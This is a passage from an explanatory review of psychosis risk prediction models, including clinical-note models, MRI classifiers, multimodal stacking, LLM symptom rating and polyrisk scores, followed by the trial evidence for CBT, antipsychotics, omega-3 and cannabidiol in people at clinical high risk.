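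Clinical notes have to be converted to numbers before a model can use them. The method that worked best here was TF-IDF (term frequency-inverse document frequency), which scores a word by how often it appears in a note and how rare it is in other notes. The standard formula multiplies the word's count in the note by the natural logarithm of the total number of notes divided by the number that contain the word. If a nurse's note mentions "voices" four times and one note in a hundred contains the word, the score is 4 × 4.6, or about 18. A word that also appears four times in the note, but is found in nine notes out of ten, would score only about 0.4.

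The Danish team did this for 1,000 words and then averaged each word's score over all the patient's notes from the past two years. This gave them 1,000 numbers per patient, to which they could add diagnoses, drugs, admissions and rating scales. The method ignores word order, so "hears voices" and "denies hearing voices" each count as one mention of "voices". It still did slightly better than the neural networks the researchers used to represent the meaning of whole passages.

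The algorithm, XGBoost, turns these rows into a risk score by building a long series of small decision trees. One tree might split patients by whether their score for "voices" is high, then by whether they were recently admitted. Each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones.

The researchers built the model on data from hospitals in the east and west of the region and tested it on hospitals in two towns in the middle, Silkeborg and Viborg. Its AUC was 0.70 at the hospitals used to build it and 0.64 at the test hospitals. Separate models for each disorder had AUCs of 0.80 for schizophrenia and 0.62 for bipolar disorder at the test hospitals. Schizophrenia has more distinctive symptoms, while bipolar disorder can look like ordinary depression for years.

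The team flagged the 4% of appointments with the highest predicted risk. Of the appointments flagged by the joint model, 13.0% were followed by a diagnosis of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder within five years (the PPV). The model flagged only 9.3% of the appointments that came before either diagnosis. The schizophrenia model flagged 19.4% of the appointments that came before a schizophrenia diagnosis, but its PPV was lower, at 10.8%, because the base rate was lower. The published figures imply that about 5.6% of all appointments preceded a diagnosis of either disorder, while only about 2.2% preceded a diagnosis of schizophrenia. The estimated risk after a flagged appointment was therefore a little more than twice the average for the joint model and nearly five times the average for the schizophrenia model.

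The influential words included "voices", "admission" and "discharge", but also "play" and "the game", which came from notes about patients playing board games on the ward. Much of what the joint model detects is therefore that a person has been in hospital. Notes can also contain what the psychiatrist already suspects, in which case the model's forecast repeats the clinician's. The Danish researchers found some evidence of this. The version without text had the lowest AUC but flagged future patients earliest. With text, the median time from first flag to diagnosis was 1.1 years at the test hospitals, although the model was meant to look five years ahead.

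A larger model based on patient records has better scores. Maite Arribas and colleagues developed it using the records of 127,868 patients of the South London and Maudsley NHS trust, and published it in The Lancet Psychiatry in January 2026. It estimates the risk that a patient with a first diagnosis of another mental disorder will develop a psychotic or bipolar disorder within six years. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Based Prediction Tool Flags Psychotic and Bipolar Disorder Risk* reports a C-index of 0.80 and a calibration slope of 1.02, close to the ideal of 1.

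The London team used software to search six months of each patient's notes for 66 specific symptoms and kinds of substance use, rather than counting words. The team added 11 ordinary items such as age, medication and hospital stays. The algorithm was a proportional hazards regression with LASSO, a penalty on large weights that shrinks the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. That left 28 predictors, according to The Mental Elf's *Spotting bipolar and psychosis risk earlier using routine clinical records*. The model was still effective without the items taken from the notes, whereas in Denmark the notes supplied nearly all the predictive power.

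The Mental Elf also mistakenly says the 0.80 means the model is right about 80% of the time. The figure measures how well the model ranks patients, and the share of its flags that are correct could be far lower.

The six-year risk should also be interpreted with some care, because the team followed patients for only 622 days on average. They recorded 3,150 new diagnoses, or 2.5% of the patients, but estimated the six-year risk at 8.3% using a survival analysis that allows for the short follow-up.

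The London model is not necessarily better than the Danish joint model. The London group included patients of all ages, while the Danish group included no one over 59. A wider age range probably makes ranking easier, since a model gains credit for ranking a 20-year-old's risk above a 70-year-old's. The London team built its model on four of the trust's five boroughs, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each borough. That is a stricter test than random cross-validation, but every patient still came from one trust, and HMP Global Learning Network notes that the team wants the model validated elsewhere.

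An older, simpler records model from South London uses only age, gender, ethnicity and first diagnosis, and still had a C-index of 0.73 at another NHS trust, according to *Transdiagnostic Risk Calculator for the Automatic Detection of Individuals at Risk*. The Kaiser model extends the use of records to primary care, where most patients have never seen a psychiatrist.

### Brain scans, and combining everything

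Brain scans could in principle supply information that interviews and notes don't. The ENIGMA consortium, which pools scans from research groups around the world, ran the largest test. *Using brain structural neuroimaging measures to predict psychosis onset* (2024) analyzed MRI scans of 1,165 people at CHR and 1,029 healthy people from 21 sites. Of the CHR group, 144 later became psychotic, 793 did not, and the outcomes of the other 228 were unknown.

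The team trained a classifier to tell 120 people who later became psychotic from 799 healthy people, using the thickness and surface area of regions of the cortex and the volume of structures beneath it. Different scanners give slightly different measurements of the same brain, so the team first used a statistical method called ComBat to remove differences between sites, and then adjusted for age and sex. Surface area in parts of the frontal and temporal lobes contributed strongly to the classifications.

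The classifier's accuracy was 85% on the training data and 73% on an independent set. Accuracy can mislead here because 87% of the training group were healthy, so a program that called everyone healthy would have been right 87% of the time. The classifier flagged 70% of the people who later became psychotic and 27% of the CHR patients who did not. If those rates held in a clinic where 15% of patients become psychotic, about 31% of the people it flagged would do so, which is close to the PPV of the much cheaper NAPLS-2 calculator at a threshold of 20%. The 70% figure is uncertain because the team had at most 24 future cases left for testing.

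*Multimodal Machine Learning Workflows for Prediction of Psychosis* (Koutsouleris, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) tested what a brain scan adds to the other data a clinic could collect. The study, part of a European project called PRONIA, recruited 334 patients in five countries, half at clinical high risk (CHR) and half with recent depression. Over 9 to 36 months of follow-up, 26 developed psychosis.

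The team built three models. The first used 141 measures from interviews and cognitive tests, the second used genetic risk scores for schizophrenia, and the third used maps of grey matter from MRI. At the end of the first assessment, the clinicians also judged, yes or no, whether the patient would probably become psychotic. The researchers then used stacking, in which a further model takes the first three models' scores as its inputs. They tested every version by leaving out one of the seven sites at a time.

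Among the patients with at least 18 months of follow-up, the clinicians identified 16 of the 26 future cases and wrongly expected psychosis in 33 other people. Their years of experience made no difference. The interview and cognitive model found 22 cases but had 73 false positives. The scan model found 22 of the 25 cases it could score, with 101 false positives. None of these is very useful alone. Stacking the three models gave 21 cases and 33 false positives. The best combination also included the clinicians' answers and found 22 cases with 28 false positives, which is six more cases and five fewer false positives than the clinicians alone. Its AUC was 0.90, and 44% of the people it flagged developed psychosis (the PPV).

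That best arrangement works in steps to avoid scanning everyone. Patients have the interview and cognitive tests first. While the result remains uncertain, the process adds the clinician's judgement, then the genetic score, and finally the scan. About 41% of patients would need the full set, and a more economical version cut this to 23%. The clinician's judgement was the most important input to the stacked model, which counts against the idea that the algorithms will replace it.

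The 0.90 is the highest AUC of any forecasting model here, but there are reasons to doubt it would hold in a CHR clinic. Only 26 people became psychotic, so each extra hit or miss changes sensitivity by about four percentage points. The mix of patients also made the task easier, because only 3 of the 167 depressed patients became psychotic, compared with 23 of the 167 at CHR. A model that only recognised who was depressed would therefore rank people fairly well. Within the CHR group, the interview and cognitive model still identified 87% of future cases, but its specificity was 39.6%, meaning it flagged about six in ten of the people who did not become psychotic.

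Koutsouleris and colleagues also tested a reduced version on 146 CHR patients in Zurich, 16 of whom became psychotic. This version combined the scan with seven measures from the interviews and tests. Its AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.89 in the PRONIA patients. The seven measures alone had an AUC of 0.67, so scans may add some information. The study did not test the version with clinicians' judgements and genetic scores on an outside group.

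### Speech and language

Disorganised speech is one of the defining symptoms of psychosis, so researchers have tried to measure it by computer. In 2015 Gillinder Bedi and colleagues analysed transcripts of interviews with 34 young people in New York who were at clinical high risk (CHR) of psychosis. Their program turned each phrase into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how closely each phrase followed from the one before. Combined with two measures of grammar, this identified all five people who later became psychotic, with no false alarms. But with only five cases, missing one would have cut sensitivity to 80%. In 2018 Cheryl Corcoran and colleagues trained a classifier on a group in Los Angeles and reported 83% accuracy there and 79% in the original New York group.

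In those studies, researchers tested forecasts by waiting to see who became ill. Most of the newer work with large language models (the technology behind chatbots) instead tests whether a model can rate a person's current symptoms in place of an interviewer.

*Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, July 2026) tested 11 models on 678 transcripts from 373 people, of whom 78% were at CHR and the rest were healthy volunteers. Each transcript covered the first 30 minutes of a PSYCHS interview. The researchers divided it into sections for up to 15 kinds of symptom, such as suspiciousness or hearing things. For each section, they gave the model a definition and a scoring guide, and the model returned severity and frequency scores from 0 to 6 with a short summary of the evidence. A fixed rule based on the PSYCHS criteria then turned the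 scores into a yes or no on CHR status. The models were not trained on these transcripts.

The best model was Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). It agreed with the researchers' classification at 80% of visits, with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 58%. These figures imply that about 63% of the visits involved someone who met the criteria, so a model that called everybody at risk would have been right equally often. One of the smallest models did almost that, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 5%.

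The models tended to score mild experiences too high. Two experts examined the 15 cases where the best model's score was furthest from the human rating. In eight of them, the model had treated an ordinary experience as a symptom. For instance, a person who worried about being bullied could get a high score for suspiciousness. In four more, it had counted symptoms that belonged to another section, and in two, the experts thought its score was right given the transcript. The experts also checked a tenth of the best model's summaries and found that 2.7% of those contained an invented detail that affected the score. Usually the model had written that a symptom was distressing or disabling when the person had not said so, apparently echoing the scoring guide.

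The best model's true-positive rate was 38 percentage points lower in Hartford than in Melbourne, though some sites had few participants. The model also marked symptoms as present 18 percentage points more often in non-binary participants than in men. That gap may largely reflect real differences in symptoms, because non-binary people made up 8% of the clinical high risk (CHR) group in the wider research project but fewer than 2% of its comparison group.

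The model would be less useful in a clinic than the 80% suggests. About 19% of people in clinical services meet CHR criteria, according to a pooled estimate used in other research on the same project. At that base rate, the best model's sensitivity and specificity imply that only about 35% of the people it flagged would be at CHR. The true figure is probably lower, because the comparison group was healthy, and patients with depression or anxiety are harder to tell apart from people at CHR. Zhu and colleagues expect the strongest commercial models to do better than the 11 tested, which were all open-weight models that the researchers could run on their own computers for confidentiality.

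The 80% accuracy measures how well the model matched the human rating of the same interview, not how well it predicted psychosis. That rating is itself a weak forecast, since about 15% of people at CHR become psychotic within a year. Even a model that matched it perfectly would predict psychosis only as well as the interview does. In a clinic, about 35% of the people this model flagged would meet the CHR criteria, so a flagged person would have roughly a 5% chance of psychosis in the next year (15% of 35%, plus a little for people who don't meet the criteria).

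Chen, Horga and Escola (2025) also measured present symptoms in *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk*. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini transcripts from 409 CHR patients and asked it to fill in a standard 24-item psychiatric rating scale. On the English PSYCHS interviews, the model's score for the median item was within one point of the human score 84% of the time, about the same as between two human raters. On more open-ended conversations, the model underestimated symptoms, giving an average total of 28 when the true average was 38.

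One experiment in the study shows how such a tool might eventually help a forecast. For 153 patients with at least two interviews, the researchers compared the model's estimate with the crude method of assuming that the last score still applied, which had a typical error of 7.19 points. The model's error was larger than that when it had only the latest transcript, but smaller (6.32 points) when it also had the earlier transcript and its score. A clinic could use something like this to track a patient between appointments. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the tracked scores would predict psychosis.

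### Life circumstances

The Psychosis Polyrisk Score is based on a questionnaire about risk factors and does not use psychotic symptoms. The risk factors include ethnicity, migration, childhood trauma, a parent's mental illness, recent stressful events, tobacco, cannabis, and left-handedness. A logistic regression adds them up into one score, much as a genetic risk score adds up many small genetic effects.

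*External validation and refinement of the Psychosis Polyrisk Score* (Stefanelli, Oliver and colleagues, 2026) applied the weights from an earlier European study, unchanged, to 1,642 people at clinical high risk (CHR) and 519 community volunteers from an international project with 38 sites. The C-index was 0.777, down from about 0.91 in the original group. The predicted probabilities were too high, and they matched the observed outcomes only after the researchers recalibrated them to the new group.

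Stefanelli and colleagues then built a refined version with extra items such as loneliness and neighbourhood quality, and more detail on trauma and parents' illnesses. It had a C-index of 0.876 in cross-validation but has not been tested externally. Loneliness was among the strongest predictors, but they acknowledge that a person may be lonely because the early changes of an illness have made them withdraw. In that case, the score is partly detecting the condition it is supposed to predict.

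Like the language models, the polyrisk score in this study identified people who were already at CHR. It had no time horizon, and the researchers did not follow participants to see whether those with high scores developed psychosis. Among those at CHR, higher scores were only weakly associated with more severe symptoms (a correlation of 0.24). The PPV of 91% does not apply outside the study, because the researchers recruited three people at CHR for every volunteer. The same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 44% in clinical services, where 19% of people are at CHR, and about 5% in the general population, where 1.7% are. The researchers suggest using the score between a short symptom questionnaire and a full interview, and do not recommend it for screening the general population.

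### The models compared

The last column of the table gives the AUC or C-index unless otherwise noted. Small differences between rows mean little because some groups of patients were much more varied than others. The last two rows concern a state that is already present, so their figures are not comparable with the forecasts in the other rows.

| Model | Input | What it predicts | How researchers tested it | Result |
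|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAPLS-2 calculator, Cannon and colleagues | Interview ratings, cognitive tests, life history | Psychosis within 2 years in people at CHR | Bootstrapping, then two outside groups | 0.71; outside, 0.79 and 0.63 |
| Pooled model, *Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis* | Two interview ratings, functioning, treatment | Psychosis within 12 months in people at CHR | Bootstrapping | 0.68 |
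| Danish joint model | Clinical notes | First diagnosis of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder within 5 years in psychiatric patients | Two hospital sites left out | 0.64; PPV 13.0% |
| Danish schizophrenia model | Clinical notes and other records | First diagnosis of schizophrenia within 5 years in psychiatric patients | Two hospital sites left out | 0.80; PPV 10.8% |
| South London model, Arribas and colleagues | Diagnoses, drugs, admissions, symptoms found in notes | Psychotic or bipolar disorder within 6 years in psychiatric patients | Each borough left out in turn | 0.80 |
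| ENIGMA classifier, *Using brain structural neuroimaging measures to predict psychosis onset* | MRI | Later psychosis in people at CHR | Scans kept out of training | 73% accuracy |
| PRONIA stepwise model, Koutsouleris and colleagues | Clinicians' judgement, interviews, cognitive tests, genes, MRI | Psychosis during follow-up in people at CHR or with depression | Each site left out in turn; reduced version in Zurich | 0.90; reduced version in Zurich, 0.74 |
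| Llama 3.3, Zhu and colleagues | Interview transcripts | CHR status now | Researchers' ratings of the same interviews | 80% accuracy |
| Psychosis Polyrisk Score, Stefanelli and colleagues | Questionnaire on risk factors | CHR status now | New international group | 0.777 |

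## Does treating people before they are ill prevent psychosis?

No treatment has reliably prevented psychosis in people at clinical high risk (CHR). Antipsychotics and fish oil each seemed to work in a small early trial, but later trials did not confirm the results. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) may reduce the number of people who become psychotic within a year by about a third, but the results are also consistent with no effect. Researchers who have studied nearly the same trials disagree about which is more likely.

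Minichino, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing psychosis in people at clinical high risk*, found 24 randomised trials with 3,236 participants in total. Most were small, and the largest had 342 people. These seven have shaped the argument most:

| Trial | Groups | People who became psychotic |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, 2002 | Risperidone and CBT, 31; practical support, 28 | 3 and 10 at 6 months; 6 and 10 at 12 months |
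| Vienna, 2010 | Fish oil, 41; placebo, 40 | 2 and 11 at 12 months |
| EDIE-2, UK, 2012 | CBT and monitoring, 144; monitoring alone, 144 | 23 in both groups together over up to 2 years |
| EDIE-NL, Netherlands, 2012 | CBT and usual care, 98; usual care alone, 103 | 10 and 22 at 18 months |
| NEURAPRO, international, 2017 | Fish oil, 153; placebo, 151 | 11.5% and 11.2% at 12 months |
| PREVENT, Germany, 2023 | CBT, 129; aripiprazole, 96; placebo, 55 | 21, 19 and 7 at 12 months |
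| Sequential trial, Melbourne, 2023 | CBT-based case management, 153; supportive counselling, 159 | 13 and 11 at 6 months |

### Risperidone and fish oil

In the 2002 trial, Patrick McGorry and colleagues gave 31 people CBT and up to 2 mg a day of risperidone, an antipsychotic, for six months. The other 28 got help with practical and emotional problems. The combination looked very effective when treatment ended. But over the next six months, three more of the treated people became psychotic and nobody in the other group did, so the treatment may only have delayed some first episodes. The trial also couldn't show whether the drug or the therapy had helped, because everyone in the treated group got both.

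The Melbourne clinic then ran a trial that tested cognitive therapy with and without risperidone. After a year, the estimated risk of psychosis was 10.7% among 43 people who had cognitive therapy and risperidone, 9.6% among 44 who had cognitive therapy and a placebo, and 21.8% among 28 who had supportive therapy and a placebo. Adding risperidone to cognitive therapy made no visible difference. The supportive therapy group did worse, but the groups were so small that this could easily be chance.

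The omega-3 fatty acids in fish oil are cheap and have few side effects, so if they prevented psychosis, they would suit people who mostly won't become psychotic anyway. In Vienna, Paul Amminger and colleagues gave 41 people fish oil capsules for 12 weeks. After a year, two of them had become psychotic, compared with 11 of the 40 who took a placebo. NEURAPRO repeated the experiment with 304 people, who took fish oil or a placebo for six months, and the two groups became psychotic at almost identical rates.

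Everyone in NEURAPRO also had CBT-based case management, so the omega-3 capsules may have had little further benefit. A simpler explanation is that the Vienna result, which rested on 13 cases of psychosis, was largely due to chance. Van der Gaag and colleagues think omega-3 might still help people who start with low levels of it.

### CBT

CBT for people at CHR works on how they explain their odd experiences. Someone who hears a murmur in an empty room may decide the neighbours are plotting against her. The therapist helps her consider other explanations, such as stress or lack of sleep, before the frightening one becomes a fixed belief.

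In the British EDIE-2 trial, 8% of participants became psychotic, far fewer than the researchers expected, and the two groups did not differ significantly. With just 23 cases, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

The Dutch EDIE-NL trial had 32 cases and a clear difference in favour of CBT. Its researchers screened people aged 14 to 35 whom doctors had referred to mental health services for any reason. According to the protocol, *A single blind randomized controlled trial of cognitive behavioural therapy*, patients completed a 45-item questionnaire on mild psychotic symptoms, and those who scored 18 or more had a CAARMS interview. Both groups received ordinary treatment for the problem that had brought them in, such as depression, so CBT appeared to help beyond that treatment.

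PREVENT then compared CBT, the antipsychotic aripiprazole and a placebo at 11 German university clinics. Staff screened 3,004 people with a checklist and randomised 280 adults. After a year, 16% of the CBT group had become psychotic, compared with 20% of the aripiprazole group and 13% of the placebo group. These differences were not statistically significant.

The comparison between aripiprazole and placebo is worrying, however. The results in the EU Clinical Trials Register's *Prevent* (2022) imply that people on aripiprazole became psychotic at 2.6 times the rate of people on placebo, with an interval from 1.0 to 6.7. (The entry labels the 2.6 as a logarithm, but it fits the interval and the trial's other comparisons only if it is an ordinary ratio.) The two groups had only 26 cases in total, and more than half of all participants were lost to follow-up, so this isn't good evidence that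 aripiprazole causes psychosis, but it is also no evidence that the drug prevents it.

The largest trial took place mainly at headspace centres, Australian primary care clinics for young people. In *A Sequential Adaptive Intervention Strategy Targeting Remission and Functional Recovery*, McGorry, Mei and colleagues (2023) planned to keep the more intensive treatments for the people who needed them. They first gave all 342 participants six weeks of supportive counselling, then randomised those who had not recovered to 20 weeks of either more counselling or CBT-based case management. People who were still unwell after that had 26 weeks of case management, along with either fluoxetine (an antidepressant) or a placebo.

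Neither extra treatment helped. At six months, an estimated 8.6% of people in case management and 6.9% of those in counselling had become psychotic. At a year, the estimates were 16.1% with fluoxetine and 15.3% with the placebo.

One reason may be that few people received the full treatment. Nearly half of the participants dropped out of treatment in the second stage, those in case management attended about six sessions on average, and only 27% took their fluoxetine as prescribed. Independent raters who listened to recordings of sessions judged that therapists had delivered case management as intended only about 59% of the time. But the therapists were ordinary clinicians, so a young person would probably get similar treatment from a primary care clinic. McGorry and colleagues had samples of 192 people in the second stage and 92 in the third, and the group sizes in the table include people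 whose missing results were filled in statistically.

### The dispute over the pooled results

Minichino and colleagues combined small trials in a separate meta-analysis for each kind of treatment. They report odds ratios, which are the odds of psychosis in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. A group's odds are the number of people who become psychotic divided by the number who do not. An odds ratio below 1 favours the treatment. If the interval in brackets includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

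| Treatment | Odds ratio at 6 months | Odds ratio at 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| CBT | 0.84 (0.52 to 1.35) | 0.64 (0.39 to 1.06) |
| Antipsychotics | 0.63 (0.31 to 1.27) | 0.87 (0.32 to 2.32) |
| CBT and risperidone | 0.29 (0.09 to 0.91) | 0.55 (0.24 to 1.28) |
| Omega-3 | 0.93 (0.23 to 3.76) | 0.72 (0.14 to 3.69) |

The only interval here that excludes 1 is for CBT and risperidone at six months, and by 12 months that effect was no longer significant. The omega-3 intervals are so wide that we can conclude almost nothing from them. The best estimate for CBT at 12 months is that 10% of treated people would become psychotic instead of 15%, but the interval runs from a much larger benefit to a slight harm.

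CBT had a significant effect at 18 months, with an odds ratio of 0.49 (0.27 to 0.90) in three trials. Minichino and colleagues don't count this as evidence that it works, because the three newest large trials did not measure outcomes at 18 months and had found no benefit at earlier follow-ups. After more than three years, the odds ratio was 0.58 (0.31 to 1.07) in two trials.

Van der Gaag and colleagues reply that CBT cuts transitions to psychosis by about 40% at 12 months and 36% at two to four years. Several of them have a stake in the result, since van der Gaag led EDIE-NL and his co-authors include the leaders of PREVENT and the Melbourne trials. They cite eight earlier meta-analyses of direct comparisons between treatments and controls, which all found a significant effect at 12 months, with risk ratios from 0.44 to 0.57. But these analyses reused many of the same trials, and some included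 other treatments as well as CBT, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks.

Most of the disagreement is about which trials to include. Minichino and colleagues added PREVENT, the sequential Melbourne trial and a North American trial in which 203 people received either group CBT with social skills training or supportive therapy. Van der Gaag and colleagues object that the Melbourne and North American treatments aimed to improve functioning, and that prevention needs a therapy designed to stop delusions forming. The objection matters less for the Melbourne trial, which contributed only to the six-month estimate. After six months, everyone who was still unwell received CBT-based case management, so there was no longer a comparison group.

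Researchers also disagree about an Italian trial of 58 people that found a large benefit from CBT. Van der Gaag and colleagues say that the 2025 meta-analysis excluded two trials with positive results because they were not preregistered, yet kept two others that were not preregistered either. Minichino and colleagues say they excluded the Italian trial because of problems with its randomisation, its outcome measures and the choice of which results to report. But their count of nine trials at 12 months is correct only if the Italian trial is included. If it is, removing it would probably make CBT look less effective.

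Which set of trials is better depends on what we want to know. The narrower set is a reasonable test of whether a specialised therapy can prevent psychosis, but the protocol with the largest effects has been tested in only two trials, EDIE-NL and the small Italian one. The wider set is closer to what a patient would be offered, since most clinics provide whatever kind of CBT their staff know.

Van der Gaag and colleagues also criticise the use of odds ratios, which differ more from risk ratios as an outcome becomes more common. But here the difference is small and makes CBT look slightly more effective than it is. If 15% of the control group become psychotic, an odds ratio of 0.64 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.68.

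### Why good care makes prevention harder to prove

None of the seven trials in the first table had an untreated group, so they measured only how much a treatment added to what the control group received. EDIE-2's control group had supportive listening and help finding local services. People in PREVENT's placebo group could have up to 21 appointments in a year, compared with 30 longer sessions for the CBT group.

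Suppose 25% of people would become psychotic with no help, 15% with regular supportive appointments and 10% with CBT. CBT would prevent 15 cases per 100 people compared with no help, but only five compared with supportive appointments. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 100 people per group to detect the larger difference and nearly 700 to detect the smaller one.

Minichino and colleagues suggest that case management has improved as clinics have gained money and experience, and that it may now be preventing psychosis by itself. That would explain why early successes were not repeated, though those successes could have been due to chance. It would also help explain why participants tend to improve in every group, but many would probably have improved without care. Researchers could test the idea by comparing several levels of care, but a group with no care would be hard to justify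 because these are distressed people asking for help.

The two sides also disagree about how large an effect must be to matter. Minichino and colleagues think more trials of CBT are unlikely to change the conclusion, because the existing ones together had a 90% chance of detecting a therapy that halved the risk. Van der Gaag and colleagues say halving the risk is far too high a standard, and that statins, which doctors routinely prescribe to prevent heart disease, would fail it.

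The trials could easily have missed a therapy that cut the risk of psychosis by a third, and such a therapy would be worth having. *Cannabidiol as a treatment for patients who are clinically at high risk* (Bhattacharyya, Davies and colleagues, 2025) cites economic modelling in which even a 15% reduction in transitions to psychosis would save England about £47.6 million a year. The modelling dates from 2011, though, and fewer people at clinical high risk become psychotic now than researchers believed then.

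### What a network meta-analysis can show

A network meta-analysis can compare treatments that no trial has tested against each other. If one trial compares a drug with a placebo and another compares a therapy with a placebo, researchers can estimate how the drug would do against the therapy. In 2018 Cathy Davies and colleagues used this method on 16 CHR trials and found that no treatment was significantly better than any other at preventing psychosis.

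The network meta-analysis by Davies and colleagues does not prove that nothing works, although people sometimes cite it as proof. It included 11 kinds of treatment but only 20 comparisons, so one or two trials supported almost every link in the network, and Davies and colleagues acknowledged that they could have missed sizeable effects. CBT, family therapy and a package of several psychological therapies ranked above the drugs, but the uncertainty intervals were too wide for the order to mean much.

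Indirect comparisons are valid only if the trials are similar enough that their patients could have taken part in any of them, an assumption called transitivity. Van der Gaag and colleagues doubt that it holds here, because patients have strong preferences about treatment. When PREVENT's researchers asked participants which group they would have chosen, 57% said CBT, 17% said aripiprazole and fewer than 1% said the placebo. Someone who would agree only to therapy is unlikely to join a drug trial. The control groups also differ a good deal, since some received a placebo pill with regular appointments and others received monitoring.

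These are good reasons to distrust the 2018 result, but they don't apply to the 2025 one. Minichino and colleagues compared treatments directly with their control groups, as van der Gaag and his co-authors recommend, instead of using a network meta-analysis.

### Symptoms, functioning and distress

A treatment that doesn't prevent psychosis could still be worthwhile if it helped people feel or function better. Minichino and colleagues pooled the results for mild psychotic symptoms, negative symptoms such as loss of motivation, and functioning. No treatment did significantly better than its control on any of these outcomes at any time point.

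Results from individual trials are more mixed. In EDIE-2, CBT modestly reduced the severity of psychotic symptoms at 12 months (by 0.39 standard deviations) but not at six months, and it did not significantly reduce the distress those symptoms caused. In both groups of the sequential Melbourne trial, average depression scores fell from about 24 to 20 over six months, quality of life rose a little, and social functioning barely changed. Only 27% of participants met the trial's strict definition of recovery at the end of any stage, and many of those later relapsed.

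Van der Gaag and colleagues concede that existing treatments do less for anxiety, depression and social functioning than for psychosis. They also say that CBT benefits people who develop psychosis despite it. These patients are used to talking about odd experiences and know that psychosis is possible, so they tend to start treatment sooner and accept it more readily than other first-episode patients. This is plausible, and earlier treatment is generally better, but any clinic that saw these patients regularly might provide the same benefit.

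The most promising result comes from a German trial of a package that combined CBT with group skills training, exercises for memory and attention, and education for families. After two years, the risk of psychosis among the 63 people who received the package was about a third of that among the 65 who received supportive counselling (confidence interval for the ratio 0.11 to 0.92). Both sides of the dispute consider the package promising, and van der Gaag and colleagues want the result replicated.

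### The harms of antipsychotics

Antipsychotics can cause weight gain, diabetes, sleepiness, restlessness and stiff or shaky movements. In an American trial of olanzapine, 31 people on the drug gained nearly 9 kg on average in a year, while 29 people on placebo gained almost nothing. Five people on olanzapine and 11 on placebo became psychotic, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Even if the drug caused that difference, most people taking it would not have become psychotic without it, but they still gained weight.

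PREVENT used aripiprazole, a newer drug chosen partly because it tends to cause less weight gain. Nine of the 75 people counted in the aripiprazole group had a serious adverse event, compared with none of 43 on placebo and 7 of 117 in CBT. The drug did not necessarily cause all nine, since the counts include events that treatment is unlikely to have caused, such as a broken leg and a heart attack in the CBT group.

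Other trials provide little data to compare with these figures. Minichino and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between antipsychotics and placebo, but they note that dropout is a crude measure and that trials in people at clinical high risk (CHR) rarely report specific side effects. Any benefit is also hard to interpret because antipsychotics can mask a transition to psychosis.

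### What the guidelines recommend

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, recommends offering CBT, with or without family therapy, to people at clinical high risk of psychosis. It advises against using antipsychotics to reduce their risk. The European Psychiatric Association also recommends CBT first, because it holds that clinicians should start with the least restrictive treatment. It allows low-dose antipsychotics only to stabilise adults whose symptoms are severe and getting worse after therapy has failed, and it does not recommend long-term use for prevention.

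Both sets of advice came out before the large trials of 2023, when the case for CBT as prevention looked stronger. Offering CBT is still reasonable, because people at CHR are usually distressed and therapy has few known harms. But the reason to offer it is now more to help with their present problems than to prevent psychosis.

### Cannabidiol

Some researchers hope that cannabidiol, a substance in cannabis that does not cause intoxication, will prevent psychosis where antipsychotics could not. Bhattacharyya, Appiah-Kusi and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of cannabidiol on symptoms in people at clinical high risk*, tested it because a treatment for people who mostly won't become psychotic needs to be very safe. NORML, an American group that campaigns for legal cannabis, reports in *CBD Mitigates Symptoms in Patients at Clinically High Risk for Psychosis* (2024) that 31 people completed three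 weeks on either 600 mg of cannabidiol a day or a placebo, and that those on cannabidiol had lower total symptom scores at the end. Three weeks is too short to show whether cannabidiol prevents psychosis.

CANTOP, a British trial, was meant to provide a proper test of cannabidiol's effect on symptoms, with 300 people taking the drug or a placebo for six months. It received funding in 2018 but never enrolled anyone. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain that a company had promised free cannabidiol but then changed owners several times. Other suppliers saw no way to profit, because nobody can patent a natural substance and the funder's rules limited companies' rights to the results. The team eventually found a supplier it could pay, but the extra cost set off a new review. The funder closed the trial in March 2022, partly because a similar trial was about to start abroad.

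The CANTOP team wants future grants to study unpatentable drugs to include money to buy the drugs. Any cheap preventive treatment could face the same funding problem, since a company has little reason to pay for a large trial of something its competitors can also sell.

A larger trial, STEP-PROMOTE, is planned in ten countries and will give people at CHR either cannabidiol or a placebo for two years. The University of Oxford's *Stratification and Treatment in Early Psychosis* lists a target of 376 participants, with recruitment expected to open in summer 2026. Patient.info's *Stratification and Treatment in Early Psychosis Study* lists a target of 586, an age range of 12 to 35 and an estimated completion date of December 2031. Either number would make it the largest CHR trial so far, but it may still be too small to detect a modest reduction in psychosis.

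### People flagged by an algorithm

None of the 24 trials in the 2025 meta-analysis enrolled people because an algorithm had flagged them. Minichino and colleagues included only trials that had identified participants with a recognised CHR assessment. Some trials first used a questionnaire or checklist to decide whom to assess, but none enrolled people on a score alone. The participants had also sought help. *Metacognitive Therapy for Individuals at High Risk of Developing Psychosis*, published in 2020, notes that everyone in studies of at-risk mental states up to that point had done so.

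The closest thing to treatment based on a score comes from NHS services for depression and anxiety. Newman-Taylor, Maguire and colleagues (2025), in *CBT for depression and anxiety adapted for psychosis risk in primary care*, identified patients who answered yes to either of two questions about psychotic experiences. After half a day's training, therapists gave 44 of these patients slightly adapted CBT. The therapists asked about experiences such as hearing whispers and included them in their account of what kept the patient's anxiety or depression going. About 95% completed therapy, compared with 75% of 55 similar patients who had received standard CBT in the previous six months, and more of them recovered from anxiety.

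This was not a randomised trial, and the patients who received the adapted therapy had agreed to join a study, so they may have been more motivated from the start. The researchers did not measure how many people became psychotic. The two questions are also imprecise. They identify 65% of people at risk and wrongly pick out 27% of the rest. If 19% of the patients were at clinical high risk (CHR), as in other clinical services, only about 36% of those selected would have been.

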